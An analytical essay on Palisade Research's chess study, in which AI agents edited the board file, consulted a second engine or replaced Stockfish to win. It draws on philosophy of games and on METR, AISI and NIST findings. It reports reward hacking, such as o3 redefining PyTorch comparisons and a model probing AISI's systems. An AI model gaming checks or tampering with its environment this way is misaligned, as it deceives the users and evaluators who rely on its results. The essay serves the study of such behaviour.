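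According to López's article, the likelier explanation is that the researchers didn't properly instruct the models to keep to legal moves, though it is unclear whether this point is his own or Bergstrom's. On this view, if the models had ignored such an instruction, that would have been an alignment problem, meaning a failure to make an AI system act on its makers' values. Later studies did give agents explicit prohibitions.

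An instruction to play legal moves would have ruled out only the board edit, because an agent that uses a second engine or replaces its opponent still plays legal chess. Palisade would have needed a separate rule for each of these methods, and perhaps for others that nobody had thought of. This makes it more plausible that the gaps in the prompt were accidental, but it also means that users can't rely on listing everything they don't want.

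López also rejects the idea that the models are conscious, which he thinks TIME's report implied. But whether the models are conscious doesn't settle whether they cheated. Poker programs bluff because bluffing wins money, and people can discuss how well they bluff without believing that they are conscious.

### What hacking usually involves

Palisade Research wrote in its summary that the model "attempted to win by hacking". The study's main critic in the online discussion objected to the word "hacking". Programmers call any improvised fix a hack, but to most other people hacking means something bad.

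The critic described a typical case of hacking a chess game, in which someone exploits a flaw in how a tournament's server handles input to change the position in their own game. That person has reached files that nobody meant them to reach, broken through the server's security, and gained an advantage that everyone at the tournament would call cheating. The critic found none of these three elements clearly present in Palisade's games.

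Palisade deliberately gave the agents access to the files. It built the games as a honeypot and used a standard prompt that instructed the agents to look around. But the prompt drew attention only to `game.py`, and looking around a computer is different from changing what is on it. Leaving something open also doesn't amount to giving permission. If police leave out an unlocked car to catch thieves, whoever drives it away has still stolen it. However, a parked car obviously belongs to somebody, while it is much less obvious that anybody cared about this chess position.

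The critic has a stronger case about security. In the log on Simon Willison's blog, o1-preview replaced the position with one ordinary command and didn't have to get past any protection. One of the study's defenders still thought "hacking" was accurate, because its everyday meanings range from criminal to fairly harmless.

An advantage is unfair only in a contest whose result matters to someone. The prompt didn't mention a tournament or a test of how well language models play, and Stockfish wasn't competing for a prize. But the agents couldn't rule out that the games were such a test, in which case a win from an edited board would mislead the researchers.

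So of the three, only broken security is plainly missing. Whether the access was unintended and the advantage unfair depends on what the person who set the task wanted, which is the point in dispute.

The critic was writing mainly about edits to the game file, and the argument fits some of the agents' other methods better than others. An agent that uses a second engine's moves to beat Stockfish has won against the opponent named in the task. But if the agent replaces Stockfish with a dummy program, it hasn't beaten a powerful chess engine, so it fails the task even on a literal reading.

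### When editing a game file is innocent

The critic accepted that the models knew the rules of chess, but argued that editing a game file is harmless in many ordinary situations. A programmer working on Stockfish might set up a lost position to check that the engine concedes when it should. A speed-chess player might start with a large advantage to practise finishing won games quickly. The same edit would be cheating in an online tournament, or in front of a friend who thinks they are watching someone beat Stockfish. According to the critic, an edit is cheating when people understand the game as a contest of skill and reward the winner for that skill.

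Jeffrey Ladish replied that such cases are uncommon compared with games under the standard rules. He and the critic disagreed partly because the critic listed occasions when someone edits a board, while Ladish had in mind occasions when someone wants to win at chess. The programmer and the speed-chess player change the position because they need a different one, not because anyone has asked them to win. Their cases show that an edit isn't wrong in itself, but they don't help an agent decide what someone means by asking it to win.

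The critic's remaining example is a lateral-thinking puzzle, in which someone asks for a win and the answer lies outside the chess. The critic counted the bare instruction to win as a sign of a puzzle, along with the open access and the advice to look around.

Weak clues can add up. If the odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of a real game, as assumed earlier, and each of these three details is three times as common in puzzles, then together they multiply the odds of a puzzle by 27, provided they are independent. The chance that this is a puzzle rises to 59%. But the details probably aren't independent, since an agent with a command line usually has access to a lot of files. If they count as only two independent clues, the factor is 9, and a real game is still more likely, at 68%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small change in assumptions could lead a careful agent to either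 conclusion.

The best clue to what the task called for is that the agents had no realistic chance of winning by playing chess. Someone who assumes the task has a solution can therefore rule out playing well, and the obvious thing left to try is changing the game through the computer. People often reason this way in exams, rejecting any reading of a question that would leave it without an answer.

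Unlike exam questions, though, users' requests are sometimes impossible to fulfill. An agent can then make an honest attempt and report that it failed. The chess agents could have played on, lost, and reported the loss.

A defender of the study said that people have to work out for themselves whether someone is testing their cleverness or their morals, and that the agents faced the same problem. Another commenter didn't want to encourage agents to look for tests of their morals and try to pass them, and worried that AI companies would respond to such studies by training agents to tell the two kinds of test apart. An agent with that skill might behave well only when it thought someone was checking. This is a good reason not to blame the chess agents for failing to spot a trap, but not a reason to approve of their editing the board. The defender agreed that an agent should ideally act the same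 way in a simulation as in real life.

### The locked room

The critic asked Ladish to imagine being locked in a small room where the only way out is to beat a powerful chess engine connected to an electronic lock. The computer is set up like the one in the experiment, and Ladish gets out by changing the game file. The critic asked whether it would then be fair to tell everyone that Ladish is a cheater.

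The critic concluded that whether an act is cheating depends on the social circumstances of the game, and that Palisade had judged an act from one set of circumstances by the standards of another.

A defender replied that o3's situation, as the prompt presented it, didn't resemble that of a person locked in a room. The prisoner has a pressing reason to win, and the agents had nothing comparable at stake. The prisoner also owes the captor nothing, so the captor has no right to demand a fair game. But an agent works for its user, who may care a great deal about how it gets a result.

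Suppose instead that nobody is held captive, and a friend opens the same chess program on a laptop and asks Ladish to try to beat it. If he secretly edits the file and announces that he has won, the friend will feel cheated once they find out. In an escape room, where people pay to be locked in and solve puzzles, editing the file might be exactly the clever answer that the owners hoped for, unless they had told visitors to leave the computer alone.

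The same edit looks clever in the escape room and dishonest on the friend's laptop, though Ladish isn't in danger in either. The critic is therefore right that whether the edit is dishonest depends on the circumstances. But in the original example, the edit seems acceptable partly because the prisoner needs to escape, so that example can't show whether the agents' situation was more like the escape room or the friend's laptop.

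The critic also made a narrower, stronger argument that a board edit in an unusual test is limited evidence of what an agent will do in ordinary work. A person who edits a file to get out of a locked room might never tamper with the pieces in a club game.

### Two landscaping jobs

The critic's other comparison is about bad instructions. A homeowner hires landscapers, waves an arm towards some scattered branches and twigs, and tells them to clean up all that mess. The landscapers clear the branches but also destroy a spotless white gazebo in the same area. The homeowner then has reason to find out what is wrong with the landscapers and to tell other people not to hire them.

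In a second version, instead of a gazebo, the homeowner has a modern art project made of unlabeled branches stuck roughly into the ground, right next to the scattered ones. The landscapers clear that away too. The homeowner learns only that the instruction was poor, and nothing bad about the landscapers.

Destroying the gazebo is stronger evidence of a bad crew than clearing away the art project, because good crews would rarely make that mistake. Suppose bad crews would destroy the gazebo on one job in 20 and good crews on one job in 1,000. Seeing it happen then multiplies the odds that the crew is bad by 50. If 95% of bad crews and 90% of good crews would clear away the art project, seeing that happen multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

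Applying this to the chess games requires knowing how often a competent, well-meaning agent would edit the board under Palisade's prompt. Ladish would presumably say rarely, because the rules of chess are hard to miss. The critic would expect it much more often, because nothing in the setup showed that anyone wanted a real game.

The critic conceded that the circumstances didn't clearly permit the edit, and argued only that they were also far from clearly forbidding it. That puts the chess games between the two landscaping jobs. Editing the board was more like clearing away a neat stack of branches at the edge of the mess, which could be rubbish or somebody's firewood. Doing that without asking would be a little careless, but it wouldn't be a good reason to warn the neighbours.

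Palisade's comparison of models is useful whether or not the prompt was a good one, because the gap between o3 and o1-preview needs explaining either way. Similarly, if ten crews got the same vague request and only some of them removed the stack, the homeowner would learn that the crews differ, even without knowing which had understood the request correctly.

Landscapers can also ask the homeowner, but an agent that only receives the output of its own commands has nobody to ask during a game. The closest it could come is to edit the board and then say so plainly in its report, so that a user who wanted a real game could throw out the result.

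## Whether an instruction to win permits changing the board

The two landscaping jobs differed in what the homeowner's words could reasonably mean. In Palisade's prompt the doubtful word is "win".

### Three things the instruction could mean

Someone who tells an agent to "win against a powerful chess engine" may want it to win a game of chess (the chess reading). On the record reading, they want the program that runs the game to record a win, however that happens, as a programmer might when checking that the program ends games correctly. On the resignation reading, they want the agent to make its opponent resign by any means. o1-preview seems to have followed something like the resignation reading in the log that Simon Willison copied, where it planned to create a position bad enough for the engine to resign.

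The readings differ in what they let an agent do:

| Action | Win a game of chess | Make the program record a win | Make the opponent resign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing better legal moves | yes | yes | yes |
| Taking moves from a second engine | yes in casual play, no in competition | yes | yes |
| Editing the board | no | yes | yes |
| Replacing the engine | a win, but over a different opponent | yes | only if the substitute counts as the opponent |
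| Writing a win straight into the program's records | no | yes | no, since nobody resigns |

The last row is a hypothetical case that separates the record reading from the resignation reading. In Palisade's games the two readings nearly coincide, because the game program seems to have resigned for Stockfish once the score was bad enough.

A legal win against Stockfish satisfies the chess and record readings, and also the resignation reading if the engine resigns before checkmate. The choice of reading therefore matters only for an agent that can't win legally, which in 2025 meant practically every language model.

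### Winning only by the permitted means

The philosopher Bernard Suits's account of games explains what the chess reading requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020), he held that every game has a goal that people could reach without the game. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole, which anyone could do by hand. The rules forbid the easy ways, and players accept the rules because without them there would be no game. Suits summarized playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

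Winning a game is a separate goal from reaching its end state, and it exists only within the game. Suits (1973) illustrated this with a long-distance runner, who may say that his purpose is to take part in the race, to win it, or to cross the finish line ahead of the others. A runner who took a short cut could cross the line first, but on Suits's account he wouldn't have won. The chess equivalent of the finish line is a position in which the opponent's king is under attack and the opponent has no legal move, which anyone can set up in a few seconds by rearranging the pieces without following the rules.

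According to what philosophers call the logical incompatibility thesis, nobody can win a game by breaking its rules, because whoever breaks them has stopped playing. If the thesis is right, an instruction to win at chess rules out editing the board even if the prompt doesn't mention it. López complained that the researchers hadn't properly told the models to keep to legal moves, but an instruction to win at chess would already include that requirement. An agent that edited the board would have failed the task, just as if Stockfish had checkmated it.

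In *The Rules of the Game*, Suits tells a comic story about two retired officers, Ivan and Abdul, who break every rule they can get away with. In their last chess match, Ivan rearranges the pieces to put Abdul's king in checkmate and says "I've won!" Abdul throws every piece but his king on the floor and points out that the king can now move. Ivan then glues the king to the board, and the match turns into a fight. Ivan's claim to have won depends on Abdul keeping the rule that checkmate ends the game, although Ivan has ignored the rules about moving. The chess agents also relied on others keeping the rules. o1-preview's edit worked only because the game program still scored the position by the normal rules of chess and because Stockfish, unlike Abdul, couldn't alter the board in return.

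John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) distinguishes two kinds of rules. Regulative rules govern something people would do anyway, as table manners govern eating. Constitutive rules create the activity they govern, and typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, moving a carved horse's head two squares forward and one to the side counts as a knight's move only in a game of chess.

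o1-preview's edit doesn't count as a chess move because it removed every white piece except the king, which no rule of chess allows. Editing the file can't be what disqualifies it, since ordinary moves in Palisade's games also changed a text file. If an agent had overwritten the file with exactly the line that a legal move would have produced, most chess players would probably accept this as a clumsy way of moving, much as they accept a move written on a postcard.

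Critics of the study can also challenge the phrase "in context C" in Searle's formula, because they doubt that the context was a game of chess. A dialogue by Suits in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games* contains the same disagreement. One man is racing from A to C under a rule against passing through B. Another is going to a concert at C and can't understand why he has been forbidden to go through B. The racer realises that whoever gave the order "must have thought you were in the race". To the critics, the agents were more like the concertgoer, who only had to arrive and had no reason to follow a racing rule. Neither Suits nor Searle can prove the critics wrong, because a definition of winning at chess doesn't show whether anybody asked for a game of chess.

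### Rule-breakers who win anyway

Other philosophers doubt that cheats never win. In *Can Cheaters Play the Game?* (1981), Craig Lehman used the example of Gaylord Perry, a baseball pitcher whom many fans suspected of throwing illegal spitballs. He asked whether anyone seriously wants to say that no baseball game is ever played when Perry pitches, or that Perry has never won one (quoted in MacRae 2023, *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*). Lehman concluded that, because of custom and convenience, players needn't obey every rule to play or win. But he conceded that a game breaks down if they violate too many, and that there may be ideal cases in which players must follow the rules exactly.

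If Lehman is right, the ordinary meaning of "win" includes some dishonest wins, and telling an agent to win doesn't by itself exclude them.

MacRae agrees about baseball but thinks chess is different. The rules of chess specify every permissible move, so he thinks any other move is void, like an invalid will, which has no legal effect. A forged will, by contrast, also exposes the forger to punishment. In hockey, a player who holds back a faster opponent commits a foul, and both the foul and the penalty are part of the game. Referees sometimes miss fouls, so cheats in such sports can win. MacRae also objects to counting how many rules someone has broken, since a bank robber isn't law-abiding just because most of what he did in the bank was legal.

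Lehman's reply applies best to an agent that takes its moves from a second engine. Such an agent is rather like Perry, since it breaks only a competition rule. If a human did this in a tournament, people would say that he had won, and the organisers would take the prize back when they found out. A board edit is closer to the breakdown that Lehman concedes, because it replaces the whole game so far with another.

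### What arbiters do about an altered board

The Laws of Chess can help check whether chess players treat an illegal change to the board as void. FIDE (2022) approved the current version, which took effect in January 2023. FIDE's council sent a new draft to a working group in August 2026, and FIDE (2026) lists no new Laws among its General Assembly's decisions that September.

Under the Laws of Chess, a position is illegal if no series of legal moves could have reached it. The position in o1-preview's log was probably legal, because it seems to have had two kings and a black queen, and a real game can come down to those pieces. An arbiter would still object to how the position arose. If anyone finds during a game that a piece has been irregularly moved from its correct square, the arbiter restores the position from just before that happened, or the last one that anybody can identify, and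 play continues from there. The arbiter cancels an illegal move in the same way and gives the opponent two extra minutes. A second illegal move by the same player normally loses the game.

In a tournament, then, the arbiter would have undone o1-preview's change to the board, and the game would have resumed from the earlier position. This mostly supports MacRae, because the arbiter would have done more than penalise the player.

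But FIDE also accepts some wins that came from broken rules. In rapid games where the arbiters can't watch every board closely, a player normally has to object to an illegal move before making their own next move. If neither the player nor an arbiter steps in, the illegal move stands. In any game, a result the players have signed stands even if it is incorrect, unless the arbiter decides otherwise.

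Resignation is an especially weak point in the rules. Under FIDE's rules, a checkmate wins only if the move that produced it was legal, but resignation has no such condition. A player who resigns loses unless the opponent couldn't possibly give checkmate from that position. If a player resigned without noticing that the opponent had removed one of their rooks, they would lose, at least until an arbiter heard what had happened. By getting the engine to resign, o1-preview chose a way to profit from the altered board that chess officials would find relatively hard to undo on the letter of the rules.

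Besides its specific rules, FIDE forbids any action that will bring the game of chess into disrepute, and an arbiter can punish this with anything from a warning to loss of the game or expulsion from the event. A player who sneaks a captured piece back onto the board might receive only the two-minute penalty for an illegal move if the arbiter thinks it was a mistake. If it looks deliberate, the arbiter can use the disrepute rule to declare the game lost. The rule also covers misconduct that nobody thought to list, such as getting a weaker player to take the opponent's place.

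According to the preface to FIDE's Laws of Chess, the Laws can't cover every situation, and arbiters should reason from similar cases. Umpires in other sports have done the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an 1887 baseball game in which a Louisville player who had already scored got in the way of the Brooklyn catcher so that a teammate could score too. The rules forbade interference only by base runners, and he was no longer one, but the umpire called the teammate out anyway. If the umpire had followed the rules as written, players would have had a reason to wrestle fielders, which isn't a skill baseball is meant to test. The rules were later changed to ban this kind of interference.

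The Laws did not bind Palisade, since they cover over-the-board play and FIDE only recommends them for competitive games that it doesn't rate. They are still good evidence of what chess players mean by a win. Players sometimes let a tainted result stand, but hardly any would call rearranging the pieces a way to win.

### Limits that go without saying

The umpire worked out an unwritten limit from the purpose of the game. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Paul Grice argued that people do something similar whenever they talk. He proposed that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means giving as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more, and being truthful, relevant and clear. They then work out what the speaker must have in mind for this to be true. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round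 the corner. The driver can infer that the garage is open, though the passer-by hasn't said so, because there would be little point in mentioning it otherwise.

Instructions rely on the same kind of inference. A manager who asks for fewer customer complaints doesn't add that nobody should disable the complaints form. The staff can work that out, because they know why a company would want fewer complaints.

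A competent person given Palisade's prompt would notice that it mentions chess and a strong opponent, details that would be odd if any route to a recorded win would do. They would probably conclude that they should play legal moves, leave Stockfish alone and report the result honestly. Breaking these limits would spoil almost any purpose someone could have for requesting a chess win, whether measuring the player's strength, practising against the engine or enjoying the game afterwards. Whether they may use a second engine is less clear. Doing so would ruin a test of the model's own chess, but it might be fine with someone who only wanted to see Stockfish lose.

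On Grice's account, a listener should infer an unstated meaning only if it is needed to make sense of what the speaker did. The agents had to use the command line and explore their environment just to submit moves, so neither being given command-line access nor needing to explore implies permission to edit the board.

A critic could answer that researchers who knew the agent could edit the file, and objected to it, would have said so. That is a fair objection to Palisade, whose team expected some models to rewrite the file. But an agent reading the prompt could not know what the team expected, and an ordinary user might have left the file open to editing without thinking about it.

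The almost unbeatable opponent is harder to explain, because cooperative speakers don't usually ask for the impossible. The solution may lie outside the chess, as it did for the prisoner in the locked room, but other assumptions could also explain the request. The instructor may not realise how badly language models play, may want to see how long the agent lasts, or may be giving the same prompt to several models, some of them much stronger. Grice thought that when several assumptions fit equally well, what the speaker implies is indeterminate.

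An agent in that situation has some reason to doubt that the instructor expects a win by ordinary play, but that doubt falls well short of permission to edit the board. A shop manager told by the owner to outsell the supermarket across the road may well decide that it can't be done, but it would be strange to conclude that the owner must therefore want the supermarket's locks changed.

Grice also pointed out that speakers can cancel what their words would otherwise imply. If Palisade had added that it didn't care how the agents won, or that the task was a puzzle, it would have removed, or at least greatly weakened, the ordinary limits on board edits. The sentence The Decoder quotes from the prompt includes neither statement.

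### Facts about the instructor

The most useful fact would be why the instructor wanted the win. Someone comparing the chess strength of several models needs the chess reading, including the competition ban on outside help. Someone who only wants to watch Stockfish lose a proper game needs the chess reading without that ban. A programmer checking whether the game program records results correctly means the record reading and would accept an edited board. The same programmer might instead want the resignation reading when testing whether the engine resigns when it should.

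The meaning of the instruction also depends on what the instructor knew. Someone who didn't know that the model could edit the board file, and thought the model might be good at chess, almost certainly wanted a real game. Someone who knew that the model could edit the file and that no model could beat Stockfish, and still sincerely wanted a win, was probably setting a puzzle.

Palisade's aims can't settle which of the three readings is right, because it was running a honeypot and had no use for a win of any kind. The remaining option is to imagine a user who gave the same instruction and meant it, but the instruction gave no reason for wanting to win.

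## Four tests for an exploit, applied to the chess runs

Palisade's prompt gave no reason for wanting a win, so its wording alone isn't enough to classify what the agents did. People who test AI systems often face this problem when deciding which solutions to accept and which to reject as exploits, meaning solutions that take advantage of a gap in the task instead of doing it.

Published definitions of an exploit differ, but most rely on one or more of four tests. Under the bug test, a solution is an exploit if it depends on a software defect. Under the proxy test, it is an exploit if it satisfies a measure without producing the outcome the measure stands for. Under the endorsement test, it is an exploit if the task's designer, fully informed, would reject it. Under the rule test, it is an exploit if it breaks a rule that governs the task. The four tests give different results for the chess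 games, and the results often differ among editing the board, using a second engine and replacing the opponent.

### A defect in the software

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contains something close to the bug test. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had caught models getting impossibly high scores on its programming and research tasks. It described the models as exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the task setup, and the bug test includes only the first of these.

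Identifying a bug requires a standard for what the software should do. The narrowest standard is the software's own documentation, and by that standard nothing in the chess setup was broken. The game program read the position from its file, as its programmer had written it to do. Stockfish searched the position it received, and the Universal Chess Interface leaves it to other software to check that a position makes sense. The operating system let the agent overwrite the file because the agent's account had permission. A board edit is therefore not an exploit under the bug test.

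The same goes for the other two methods. Running another copy of Stockfish is an ordinary use of a command line, and swapping the opponent's program takes only permission to change a file or a setting. Klein reports in the Chess.com article *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that Palisade also asked language models how they would win against an engine. Their answers included using a local chess engine, starting a copy of Stockfish and patching the game script to force a win. None of these plans requires finding a bug.

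A chess program could still be called defective for accepting whatever position it finds in a file, even if it does so by design. But a check for illegal positions probably wouldn't have stopped o1-preview. In Simon Willison's copy of the log, only the counters at the end of the new position line reveal the edit. They put the game at Black's first move, when White has made only one move, but also record eight single moves since the last capture or pawn move. A program could check for that, but an agent could get past the check by writing more believable numbers.

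The program didn't compare the stored position with the moves that led to it, and whether that is a defect depends on what the program was for. A plain file is good enough for two friends playing on a shared laptop. For an unattended game against an agent that can write to the file, it is a poor design, and security specialists count badly set file permissions as a weakness. But Palisade was running a honeypot, which needs an open shortcut, so the writable file was not a defect in its experiment.

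The case is different for an ordinary user who left the file open by accident. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It argues that the underlying problem in such cases "isn't the bug itself" but the designer's wrong assumption about how the simulated world works, often about a detail the designer never considered. A user who never thought about the file would have assumed that the position changes only when a player moves, which would be false even if every program on the computer worked perfectly.

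The bug test therefore misses much that almost anyone would call an exploit. In one of METR's cases, OpenAI's o3 changed how PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, compares two values. The scoring program then always found o3's answer equal to the correct one. PyTorch deliberately lets programmers redefine comparisons, so o3 didn't need a bug in the library.

The test also catches solutions that the designer wants. In a cybersecurity exercise, the task is to find a defect and use it. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In one set of exercises, models were supposed to attack a server using a particular vulnerability. In at least 4.8% of the records, a model succeeded by crashing the server with a generic attack instead. Both the intended attack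 and the crash use a weakness in the server, so the test doesn't distinguish them.

None of the three chess methods counts as an exploit under the bug test, but neither would o3's trick with PyTorch, so this result is weak evidence that the agents behaved acceptably.

### A recorded win and a chess victory

The proxy test comes from the usual definition of specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The height was a good proxy for stacking only while the block was upright.

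Palisade used a recorded win as a proxy for beating Stockfish. The resignation rule added a second proxy, because the program treated a score of five pawns down as a sign that the game was lost. That is sensible in ordinary chess, where a strong opponent would nearly always win from there, but not when the agent has written the position itself.

A win record that includes hacked games can badly overstate a model's chess strength. According to BGR, o1-preview won seven of its 123 games, all of them by hacking. A researcher who saw only the results, counted the other 116 games as losses and took Stockfish's rating to be 3650 would calculate a rating for o1-preview about 490 points lower, near 3160. That is more than 300 points above Magnus Carlsen. A ranking by wins would also place o1-preview above models that stuck to legal moves and lost, a kind of unfairness that NIST mentions in its longer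 account of CAISI's work.

Under the proxy test, editing the board is an exploit if the intended outcome was a chess victory. Klein compares it to asking Google Maps for driving directions from Baltimore to Bermuda and getting a route over an invented 800-mile bridge. The comparison works for someone who wants to reach Bermuda, since directions are useless without a road. But a programmer testing whether the game program resigns when it should wants only the resignation, and an edited board produces a real one.

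The proxy test has trouble with failed attempts, because an agent that never satisfies the measure hasn't exploited it. Most of o1-preview's attempts failed. Klein found what may be an example of a bad attempt. He prints this as a position that agents inserted:

`6k1/8/8/8/8/8/8/5qK1`

Black has a king and a queen, but the queen is undefended and stands next to White's king. If it is White's turn, White takes the queen and the game is a draw, because only the two kings are left. Stockfish would immediately score the position as level, so the program would have no reason to resign on its behalf. If it is Black's turn, the position is illegal, because White must have just left its king in check. Klein acknowledges that the line may contain an error.

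In one of METR's own programming tasks, the agent often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were in its files. METR counted these failed attempts as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but it admitted that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating. Counting failed attempts makes sense for someone studying what models tend to do, and Palisade's 37% for o1-preview includes them. Someone who only wants to know whether a score is reliable can leave them out.

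Two versions of the proxy test differ when an agent gets help from a second engine. Krakovna and colleagues compare what an agent did with the outcome its designer wanted. Hamin and Edelman, who are concerned with tests of ability, say a model cheats when it takes advantage of a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice, so that the result is no longer a valid measurement.

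Suppose an agent gives its own copy of Stockfish more time than the opponent has, plays the moves it suggests, and wins. If the intended outcome was a win against Stockfish, the agent achieved it in a legal game. If the task was supposed to measure how well the model plays chess, the result is worthless, because it measured the other copy of Stockfish. The closest cases in Hamin and Edelman's records are models that searched the internet for walkthroughs of an exercise, which they call "solution contamination". Board edits and replaced engines fit their category of "grader gaming", which covers solutions that score well by fooling the automatic scoring.

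An agent that replaces the engine fails on both versions. The record lists a win over Stockfish, but Stockfish didn't lose, and the agent showed only that it could beat a weak program.

Hamin and Edelman's definition gives a surprising result for Palisade's own experiment, which measured how often agents would tamper with the game, not how well they played chess. A board edit was one of the things Palisade was counting, so it didn't spoil the measurement, but an agent that played honestly because it recognised the trap would have.

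### What a fully informed designer would reject

Many definitions of reward hacking refer to the designer's intent. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, defines it as optimizing a reward signal at the expense of that intent. For measurement purposes, NIST similarly treats a solution as cheating if it went against the evaluator's intent. The solution need not break a rule in the prompt, and it counts whether or not the model understood, or should have understood, that it was unwelcome.

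People could apply the endorsement test, at least in principle, by showing the designer exactly what the agent did and asking whether they accept it. The designer has to be fully informed because people can approve of a result that has fooled them. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp objects. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, so that the evaluator thought it was holding the object. The evaluator approved, but wouldn't have done so after seeing the scene from the side.

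People can also come to accept a solution that looked wrong at first once they have full information. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against Lee Sedol in 2016 that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place that move at one end of a spectrum and the flipped Lego block at the other, and say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. The endorsement test isn't objective either, because it depends on a particular person's judgment.

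In the chess games, that person could be the experimenter at Palisade who wrote the task, or an imagined user who sends the same prompt and really wants the task done.

The experimenter would reject a board edit, even though Palisade built the games as a honeypot to see whether agents would hack them. The Decoder says the researchers neither expected nor asked for the edit. A member of Palisade's team wrote that they had expected the model to hack its environment, but that some of its methods surprised them. Either way, people can expect something without approving of it. A shop owner might leave a marked banknote on the floor to see whether the staff hand in lost money, expecting a few to keep it. The owner is glad to learn which ones do, but still thinks they should have handed it in. Klein quotes a similar attitude from Palisade's study: "We would like AIs to be trustworthy, to help humans,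 and not cheat them."

By the experimenter's judgement, all three methods are exploits, since Palisade counted them all as hacking. But this judgement is less informative than a designer's usually is, because the experiment was a honeypot. Designers normally want the task done, so if they reject a solution, it probably failed to give them something they needed. Palisade had no use for a win, and its objection to the edits comes from a view about how AI agents should behave, which its critics dispute. Citing Palisade's disapproval as proof that the agents cheated is therefore circular.

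Palisade would also have rejected practically every win an agent could achieve. No model in the study had a realistic chance of beating Stockfish with its own moves, so Palisade could endorse only an honest loss. It is reasonable to want that from an agent, but the agents' instructions were to win.

Finally, when a designer has considered whether an agent should be able to change a file and has left it open, the agent usually has permission to change it. A honeypot is an exception, because its designer leaves a shortcut open without permitting anyone to take it. An agent that inferred permission from the open file would therefore have been wrong about Palisade, though it might have been right about many other careful designers.

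Klein calls one part of the study entrapment. Palisade told GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", and both went from almost never cheating to cheating more than two thirds of the time. In law, entrapment can excuse a defendant if police induced them to commit a crime they wouldn't otherwise have committed, but the act is still illegal. Similarly, the pressure in Palisade's prompt may be a reason to blame the models less, but it doesn't make a designer any more likely to accept an edited board as a win.

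Judging the runs by what an imagined user would accept avoids the oddities of the honeypot, but the verdict then depends on which user we imagine. Someone measuring how well a model plays chess would reject all three methods. Wins from editing the board or replacing the engine don't reflect the model's chess ability, and a win from using a second engine reflects that engine's ability instead.

A programmer testing how the engine resigns would accept the board edit. It is the quickest way to put Stockfish in a lost position, and the programmer might well have made the same edit by hand. They would also accept the use of a second engine, although it might take a long time to win. But they would reject replacing Stockfish, which would ruin this test as well as the skill test. The game program uses the score Stockfish reports to decide whether to resign, and a dummy engine might report a meaningless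 score or none at all.

Chess.com once accepted outside help for a similar reason. It normally bans players from using computer assistance, but Klein describes a game against a bot modelled on Carlsen in which Madalina-Maria Lejean-Anusca, a national master who works for Chess.com's children's site, asked ChatGPT for every move and followed its recommendations without question. Chess.com allowed this because the purpose was to find out how well ChatGPT played, and Klein thought it did not play very well.

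If nobody knows who sent the prompt, the endorsement test gives a proportion instead of a yes or no. Under the invented odds used earlier for whether the task is a real game or a puzzle, between 41% and 68% of the people who might send the prompt would reject a board edit. A cautious agent could also consider the consequences of each mistake. A puzzle-setter whose agent plays honestly and loses can try again with a hint, but a researcher whose agent edits the board without mentioning it might publish a false result.

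### Chess rules, task rules and unwritten limits

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a version of the rule test. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or explicitly disallowed in order to reach a goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. AISI applies this definition to cybersecurity exercises with a defined scope and written rules, where a model has to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers in a simulated environment. Common ways of cheating include searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that isn't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

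Written limits make it easy to judge whether an action is an exploit, even when the task is impossible. AISI once misconfigured an exercise so that no model could solve it. The model it was testing kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Much like the chess agents, that model had no legitimate way to succeed. But AISI had specified what the model could attack, so AISI's own systems were clearly off limits.

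The sentence The Decoder quotes from Palisade's prompt sets a goal and forbids nothing. Anyone applying the rule test first has to decide which rules governed the chess games.

If the rules of chess governed the runs, editing the board clearly broke them. TIME described the edit as "in effect making illegal moves". Using a second engine breaks only a competition rule, and replacing the opponent breaks no rule of play.

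If only the task's stated rules count, none of the three methods broke one. An agent that replaced the engine failed the task, but that is different from breaking a rule.

David Joerg, Chess.com's head of special projects, told Klein that anyone who wants AI to play by their rules has to say exactly what those rules are. If you tell an AI to get from A to B and don't ban jetpacks, he said, you shouldn't be surprised if it builds one. Hamin and Edelman likewise advise evaluators to set clear rules in their prompts. This is good advice, but an action isn't allowed just because the prompt doesn't mention it.

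The jetpack comparison is too generous to the board edit. An agent that beats Stockfish with help from another engine is like the traveller with a jetpack, who does get to B and would impress most people. An agent that edits the board is more like a traveller who stays at A and moves the signpost for B there.

An agent can also break unwritten limits, which a competent person would infer from the request. If the user wanted a game, editing the board or replacing the engine breaks these limits, and using a second engine may break them.

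METR has some evidence that people respect limits of this kind. It pays humans to attempt the same tasks as its models, with more money for higher scores, and it knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. METR adds that people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and that a few do. Its tasks were more obviously tests of skill than Palisade's prompt was. The comparison therefore suggests that most people leave a scoring program alone when they know they are being measured, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do with an unexplained request to beat Stockfish.

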